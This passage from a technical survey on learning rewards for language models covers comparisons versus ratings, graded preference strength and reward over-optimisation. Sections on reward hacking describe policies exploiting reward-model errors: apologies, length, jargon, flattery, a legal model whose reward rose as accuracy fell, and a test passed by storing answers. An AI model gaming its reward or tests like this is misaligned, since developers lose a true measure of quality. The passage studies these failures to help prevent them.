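The pattern fits the theory, since payments improved the results on important pairs and worsened them on style. But both methods were close to chance on the pairs overall, and both models lost to GPT-4 more than 94% of the time. The results also depended heavily on the penalty coefficient $\beta$, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, the method with payments favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both did so only 34% of the time. Payments have not yet been shown to help a stronger model.

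### How many numbers are needed?

Developers may not need a number for every comparison. With proportional choices, the comparisons determine the ratios between the answers' values on each prompt, so one reliable number per prompt would set the scale. In the earlier example, learning that A is worth 0.09 on the first prompt and B is worth 0.75 on the second would settle the choice in favour of B.

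For error-free comparisons, Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method called Acceptable Range Voting. It keeps distortion below a constant, however many options there are, by asking each voter extra numerical questions. The number of questions is proportional to $\log^2 m$, where $m$ is the number of options. For a million strategies, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400. But this result is for elections. If prompts take the place of voters, a developer would need numerical answers for every prompt, or a way to predict them from similar prompts.

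Zhao and colleagues also suggest telling annotators to call two answers equal unless one is significantly better. This would stop small improvements in style from counting as wins, but it only works for tasks where a coarse judgement such as success or failure is enough. A developer who already knows which strategy is useful could tell annotators to reward it, for instance by not marking down unnecessary backtracking, but this wouldn't help to discover a strategy nobody had thought of.

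### Are ratings better than comparisons?

People's ratings can be biased as well as noisy, so they may not show how much better one answer is than another. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) compare ratings with preferences for a fixed dataset of single actions in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. They assume that a better action gets a higher rating on average, but that the size of the difference may be distorted. In their main example, an action with reward $r$ between 0 and 1 gets an average rating of $r^2$.

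This bias preserves the order of the actions but makes differences near the bottom of the scale hard to detect. Rewards of 0 and 0.1 become ratings of 0 and 0.01. In general, a gap of $g$ above zero shrinks to $g^2$, which takes about $1/g^4$ ratings to detect instead of $1/g^2$. Halving the loss then takes sixteen times as many ratings instead of four.

Ji and colleagues prove that when ratings are noisy and extreme ones are more common than the learner assumes, even a pessimistic method may keep choosing a bad action, however large the dataset is. A pessimistic method can avoid this if the developer knows the exact shape of the noise, which is unlikely with human annotators. For comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, they build on Zhu and colleagues' result that the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels.

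Comparisons look better here partly because the analysis assumes they have no bias. Ji and colleagues therefore also study comparisons with the same bias as the ratings, where people choose according to their distorted rewards. For a choice between two actions, they bound the ratio of ratings needed to comparisons needed by $0.25\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is roughly the standard deviation of a rating. A standard normal approximation for small gaps gives a ratio closer to $\sigma^2$. By that estimate, fewer ratings than comparisons are needed if the ratings' standard deviation is less than 1, the full width of the scale.

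Comparisons therefore have no proven advantage when both kinds of label are equally biased. But this result models comparisons as very noisy. People choose the best possible action over the worst only 73% of the time under a logistic curve with a maximum gap of 1. Ji and colleagues suggest that comparisons work well in practice because people are less biased when they compare than when they rate. They infer this from the success of RLHF and did not measure the bias in either kind of label.

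Their theorems are about choosing the best action in each situation, which only requires preserving the order of the actions. Trade-offs between prompts also require knowing how much better one answer is than another. Under the same squared bias, an improvement from 0.9 to 1 raises the average rating by 0.19, while an improvement from 0.1 to 0.3 raises it by only 0.08. The second improvement is twice as large but looks less than half as large in the ratings. A developer who used these ratings to choose between the two improvements could make the wrong choice even with unlimited data.

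Ratings can still be good enough to train on. In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found that people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. But policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

### Slightly better or much better?

A grade, such as "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better", is a compromise between a comparison and a number. Grades are easy to collect, and ignoring them can lead to worse results. In voting theory, *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) shows that rules can give much worse results when they ignore how strongly people say they feel, even if reporting that strength is optional.

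When training reward models, Llama 2's developers tried requiring a larger gap in reward for stronger preferences, with margins such as 3, 2, 1 and 0. The developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset instead gave stronger preferences up to three times as much weight in the loss. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that developers have to pick these numbers by hand, with no model of how people grade the strength of their preferences.

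They propose to learn the boundaries between grades along with the reward model. If $s$ is the difference in reward between two answers, and $\zeta_k$ is the lower boundary of grade $k$, the probability of a positive grade is

$$P(\text{grade}=k)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-s)-\sigma(\zeta_k-s),$$

where the top grade has no upper boundary. Suppose the boundaries are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative ones for the other answer, and the true difference is 2. The model then predicts these grades:

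| Judgement of the first answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 27% |
| Better | 35% |
| Slightly better | 20% |
| About equal | 11% |
| Worse, by any amount | 8% |

Training finds the rewards and boundaries that make the observed grades most probable. It also penalises large boundaries. Without this penalty, if the model fits every grade correctly, each doubling of all the rewards and boundaries would reduce the loss further.

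Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets with seven grades, from −3 to +3. The table shows average scores on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better answer.

| Training data | Starting model | Best of three earlier methods | Learned boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 80.0% | 77.9% |
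| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr 7B | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral 7B | 75.6% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr 7B | 73.0% | 76.4% |

Learned boundaries did better in three of six cases. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, they did better in four of six, so they do not consistently improve accuracy in picking the right answer.

Predicting the strength of a preference is a more relevant test. On 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted boundaries to reward models already trained with the earlier methods, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. The earlier methods also train on the grades, so the advantage seems to come from learning the boundaries and the rewards together.

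When the new model picked the wrong answer on RewardBench, its scores differed by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for a standard Bradley–Terry model. This makes its mistakes look much less severe, but the penalty on large boundaries also tends to keep its scores small, so a gap of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both models.

Grades can be compared across prompts only if "significantly better" means about the same thing for a poem as for a medical question. The top grade also has no upper limit. An annotator would probably give it to safe medical advice compared with dangerous advice, and also to a complete recipe compared with an empty answer, although the medical advice may matter far more. A stated payment could express that difference in importance.

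#### Signs of strength in existing data

Some datasets contain clues about how strong a preference is, even though annotators weren't asked to rate it. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and annotators are more likely to agree about a pair when the difference is clear. *ResponseRank* trains reward models on such clues without assuming a formula that converts them into differences in reward.

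The method sorts a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest, for instance by how quickly one annotator made them. It then trains the reward model to give larger differences to stronger preferences. For three comparisons with predicted differences $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, strongest first, the model maximises the probability

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_3}}{e^{s_3}+1}.$$

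The last factor is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and a group with only one comparison gives exactly the Bradley–Terry loss. Because each annotator's comparisons are sorted separately, it doesn't matter if one annotator is slower than another.

In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed only 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model. The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers, and tested the reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The results depended on the clue:

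- **Agreement between annotators** raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over a Bradley–Terry model, and matched that model's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.
- **Stated strength**, either slight or clear, raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- **Response time** did not help. Annotators also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength.

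Agreement among annotators worked best, but it requires several people to judge the same pair. This agreement is a small sample of the choice percentages that the Bradley–Terry model relies on, so it has the same weakness. Annotators may all agree about an obvious spelling mistake and disagree about a medical error that is hard to spot.

Accuracy benchmarks measure only how often a reward model gives the better answer the higher score, so better accuracy doesn't prove that the model has learned how much better that answer is. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to comparisons so that scores reflect absolute quality. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points for three model sizes and rose by 0.7 points for the largest. These changes are little evidence of whether the labels made the scores reflect quality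 more accurately. *ResponseRank* proposes a more direct measure, the correlation between true and predicted reward differences over many pairs of answers. Computing it exactly requires the true rewards, which researchers have in simulations but not for human preferences.

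## How does a learned reward hold up when a model is trained against it?

Accuracy benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. The reward model's scores can then keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

### How a rare error becomes common

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's answers contains an apology, and the reward model ranks these answers above all others but otherwise ranks answers perfectly. About 0.2% of random pairs include an apology, so the reward model is at least 99.8% accurate. A developer then uses best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps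 the one with the highest score.

| Answers generated | KL divergence from the original policy | Chance that the chosen answer contains an apology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |

The answer that the reward model scores highest is nearly always the best one when there are ten to choose from, but it is usually an apology when there are 1,000. Training a model against the reward model with reinforcement learning can have the same effect.

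### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to fit smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

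With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. (This $\beta$ is different from the penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective.) If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a gold reward of 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, and returns to zero at 25. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak reward. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

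Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the KL penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold reward, so its effect resembled stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

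#### Why the true reward falls

Random errors alone would not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for high noise, so only half of any increase in the score is an increase in true reward. The true reward is lower than the score, but it keeps rising.

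The researchers attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. If the longer answer was always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score answers higher the longer they get, without limit. The policy then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should help. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model and the same coefficients, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

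$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

### How far can a given dataset take a policy?

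*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Dropping the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

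$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit comes from the number of answers compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the labels contain no information about the rest. On average, the best of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, so even a perfect choice among the compared answers can't gain much more than that.

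If $p$ is 1%, 60,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 600,000 allow at most 4.3. Ten times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 15%. The divergence worth permitting also grows slowly, from about 7.1 to 9.4.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and fitting much smaller ones to between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest model, with error-free labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. The test used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates RLHF, without training a policy or asking people for labels.

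Real training can go wrong much sooner than these curves suggest. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal-reasoning model during reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 examples, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only four. As accuracy fell, the answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

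### Accuracy is an incomplete test

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) shows that this accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performs. Among eight strong reward models in one of its groups, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring reward model produced the best policy.

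A benchmark closer to the intended use may better predict how reward models perform when used for training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated more strongly with their ranking after PPO training (0.37) than the rankings from two other personalised benchmarks did (0.03 and 0.14), but 0.37 is still too weak a correlation for choosing a reward model.

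#### More accurate judges, worse stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that act as judges by reading two stories and naming the better one. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate at every size than those that answered immediately. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, supplied the correct labels and rated the final policies.

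The researchers then used each judge to train policies, applying DPO to new pairs of stories that the policy wrote. In seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating. Further training could also make a judge more accurate but less effective for training policies. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced better policies than a later version with 82.3%.

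Over-optimisation seems to be part of the explanation. One policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. Across the eight settings, policies trained by reasoning judges finished an average of 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 points for those trained by the other judges.

However, the model that rated the policies also answered without reasoning, so it may share the preferences of judges that do the same. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from a policy trained with these immediate judges in only 42. Highly rated policies could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

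#### A reward model must separate the answers

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason why a reward model's accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the model's scores, but the speed of training depends on how far apart they are.

| | Bad | Fair | Good | Pairs in the right order | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
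| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.17 |
| Reward model 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.17 |

Policy-gradient training raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. Model 1 scores the good answer 0.01 above the average, and model 2 scores it 0.5 above. In the simplest version of the method, the true reward initially rises 25 times as fast with model 2, even though model 2 ranks the bad answer above the fair one.

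Multiplying all of model 1's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The variance can still be low on that scale if a model's scores differ mostly among answers that the policy almost never gives. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

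The main experiment used a large reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several substitutes for it. One substitute compressed the differences between the true rewards without changing their order.

| Reward | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
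| Fitted to the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first two passes over the prompts, a learned reward worked better than the true one. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on learned rewards, and sometimes fell. After one pass, improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to have low variance.

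The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

### How small biases enter the reward

Some errors begin as slight preferences among the people or models that label the data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to write 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. They then compared four reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people.

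The reward models preferred the version with more list formatting in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. People were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (average correlation −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to (+0.36).

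The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Annotators may have had other reasons to prefer those answers, but a reward model can learn to reward lists and jargon themselves.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had not overvalued those last two features, so the correction went too far. Scores on RewardBench barely changed, so a developer relying on that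 benchmark would not have noticed the biases or the correction.

#### The case of "rather than"

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that papers on natural language processing used "rather than" about seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019, and that recent GPT models used it even more often. They also tested whether answers containing the phrase were more likely to be preferred in four preference datasets, after controlling for length. The phrase made no difference in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. It raised the odds of being preferred by 9% in the Tülu 3 data, which GPT-4o labelled, and by 24% in HelpSteer3 and 37% in HelpSteer2, which people labelled.

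Optimisation can magnify such preferences, even if they look harmless. If a feature multiplies an answer's odds of being preferred by $q$, a Bradley–Terry model gives the feature a reward of $\ln q$. The best policy under the RLHF objective then multiplies the odds of using the feature by $q^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. The table shows the result for $\beta=0.1$.

| Feature | Effect on the odds of winning | Effect on the policy's odds of using it |
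|---|---|---|
| "Rather than", Tülu 3 | × 1.09 | × 2.4 |
| Jargon | × 1.19 | × 6 |
| "Rather than", HelpSteer3 | × 1.24 | × 9 |
| "Rather than", HelpSteer2 | × 1.37 | × 23 |
| List formatting | × 1.90 | × 600 |

These calculations assume a reward model that learns exactly this preference and a policy that reaches the optimum, so actual effects may be much smaller. But Zamaraeva and colleagues did find the preference in four open reward models, which usually scored a sentence from a research paper higher with its "rather than" clause than without it. The models also scored the original higher than a version with a different clause of the same length in 67% to 71% of cases.

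It is still uncertain whether preference training caused the rise. The researchers also tested Tülu 3 8B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, and found no increase after preference training. They suggest the cause lies in the data and objectives of commercial models, which they could not examine.

Their explanation points to a general limit of comparisons. In one answer, the phrase can make the writer seem careful. Readers tire of it only when it recurs throughout a paper or a whole literature, which someone choosing between two short answers never sees.

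### Are rewards from a program safer?

Verifiable rewards avoid many of these problems. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same result whether the solution is plain or full of jargon. It also works on solutions unlike any that people have compared, so the policy can't raise its reward just by producing unfamiliar ones. This makes a correct checker far better suited to long training than a learned reward.

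A check can still measure too little of the task, even when it scores every tested case correctly. If a unit test runs a sorting function on three lists, a program that stores the three correct results will pass without being able to sort any other list.

Raychev and colleagues trained reasoning judges with a verifiable reward. A program gave a judge 1 point if its verdict matched the correct label and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning. Training on this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. But the developers needed a judge that could train a policy, and the last gains in accuracy made the judge worse at that. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the judges learned reasoning that led to the right verdicts on familiar stories but was unreliable on new ones.

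Part of an explicit reward can also have no effect. The same program gave correct verdicts an extra point if the judge was also right when the two stories appeared in the opposite order. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward in each group of attempts and divides by the standard deviation. Within a group, the bonus either doubled the reward for every correct verdict or changed none of them, so dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the bonus.

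Even with a perfect check, training is slow when the policy almost always fails. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a problem it solves half the time and about 0.001 for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Razin and colleagues' result that low reward variance slows training applies to these rewards too. A learned reward that gives credit for partial progress could train the policy faster early on, even if it is less accurate.

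### Combining checks, judges and comparisons

Developers therefore use several kinds of signal. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a common sequence in which models train first on verifiable tasks and then on learned rewards for tasks such as conversation. Tülu 3 uses the opposite order, with preference training first and verifiable rewards last. With separate stages, developers don't have to decide how much weight to give style relative to correctness, but the later stage can undo some of what the model learned in the earlier one.

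Language models now do much of the judging. For the Tülu 3 comparisons, GPT-4o rated answers using a simple rubric of helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Raychev and colleagues cite newer judges that write their own principles and critiques or work through a tree of criteria. In their own experiments, larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The best judge for a 4-billion-parameter policy had 14 billion parameters.

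A rubric makes the standard explicit, but its wording can have side effects. The models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers received randomly chosen instructions, so Zamaraeva and colleagues could compare the instructions' effects. A general instruction to be honest raised the odds of using "rather than" by 15% compared with an instruction to be helpful, while an instruction to state a level of confidence lowered them by 15%. This suggests that a specific criterion is less likely than a general one to reward the mere appearance of honesty. The experiment doesn't show how a judge would apply the same words, because the instructions were for the models writing the answers.

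Another approach is to update the reward model during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives it the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy computes its answers. These states change as the policy learns, so the reward model can adapt when the policy starts to exploit a fixed pattern such as apologising.

### Using only the ranks

GOPO keeps the learned reward but ignores the size of its scores. Choi and colleagues argue that a reward model fitted to comparisons is better at ordering answers than at measuring the differences between them. Their method generates $G$ answers to a prompt and ranks them by score. The answer in position $\rho$ then gets an advantage of

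$$2-\frac{4(\rho-1)}{G-1},$$

which runs in equal steps from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. The next table compares this with GRPO for a group in which one score is far above the rest.

| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1.2 | −0.44 | 1 |
| 1.1 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 0.7 | −0.59 | −2 |

Under GRPO, the extreme score of 9 raises the average so much that training discourages the second-best answer almost as strongly as the worst. GOPO preserves the distinctions among the other four answers. But if the 9 is a mistake, both methods encourage that answer equally. Ranks limit how much one wrong score affects the rest of the group, but they don't stop the policy from learning to repeat the error. They also give every prompt the same weight, regardless of how much its answers differ in quality.

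Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on summarisation and chat tasks, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. GOPO reached higher learned rewards throughout training, and language-model judges preferred its answers at most checkpoints. On summaries, the 8-billion-parameter GOPO model matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100. It then won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO model, so the two were about equally good.

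Some of the speed may come from larger updates. The researchers show that the random part of GOPO's update has a mean square $\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$ times that of GRPO's, which is 1.7 times for the groups of eight they used. They also find that GOPO moves away from the reference policy faster. Comparing the two methods at equal divergence from the reference policy would show how much of the benefit comes from the ranks. A higher learned reward is weak evidence of improvement, since it also rises when a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes.
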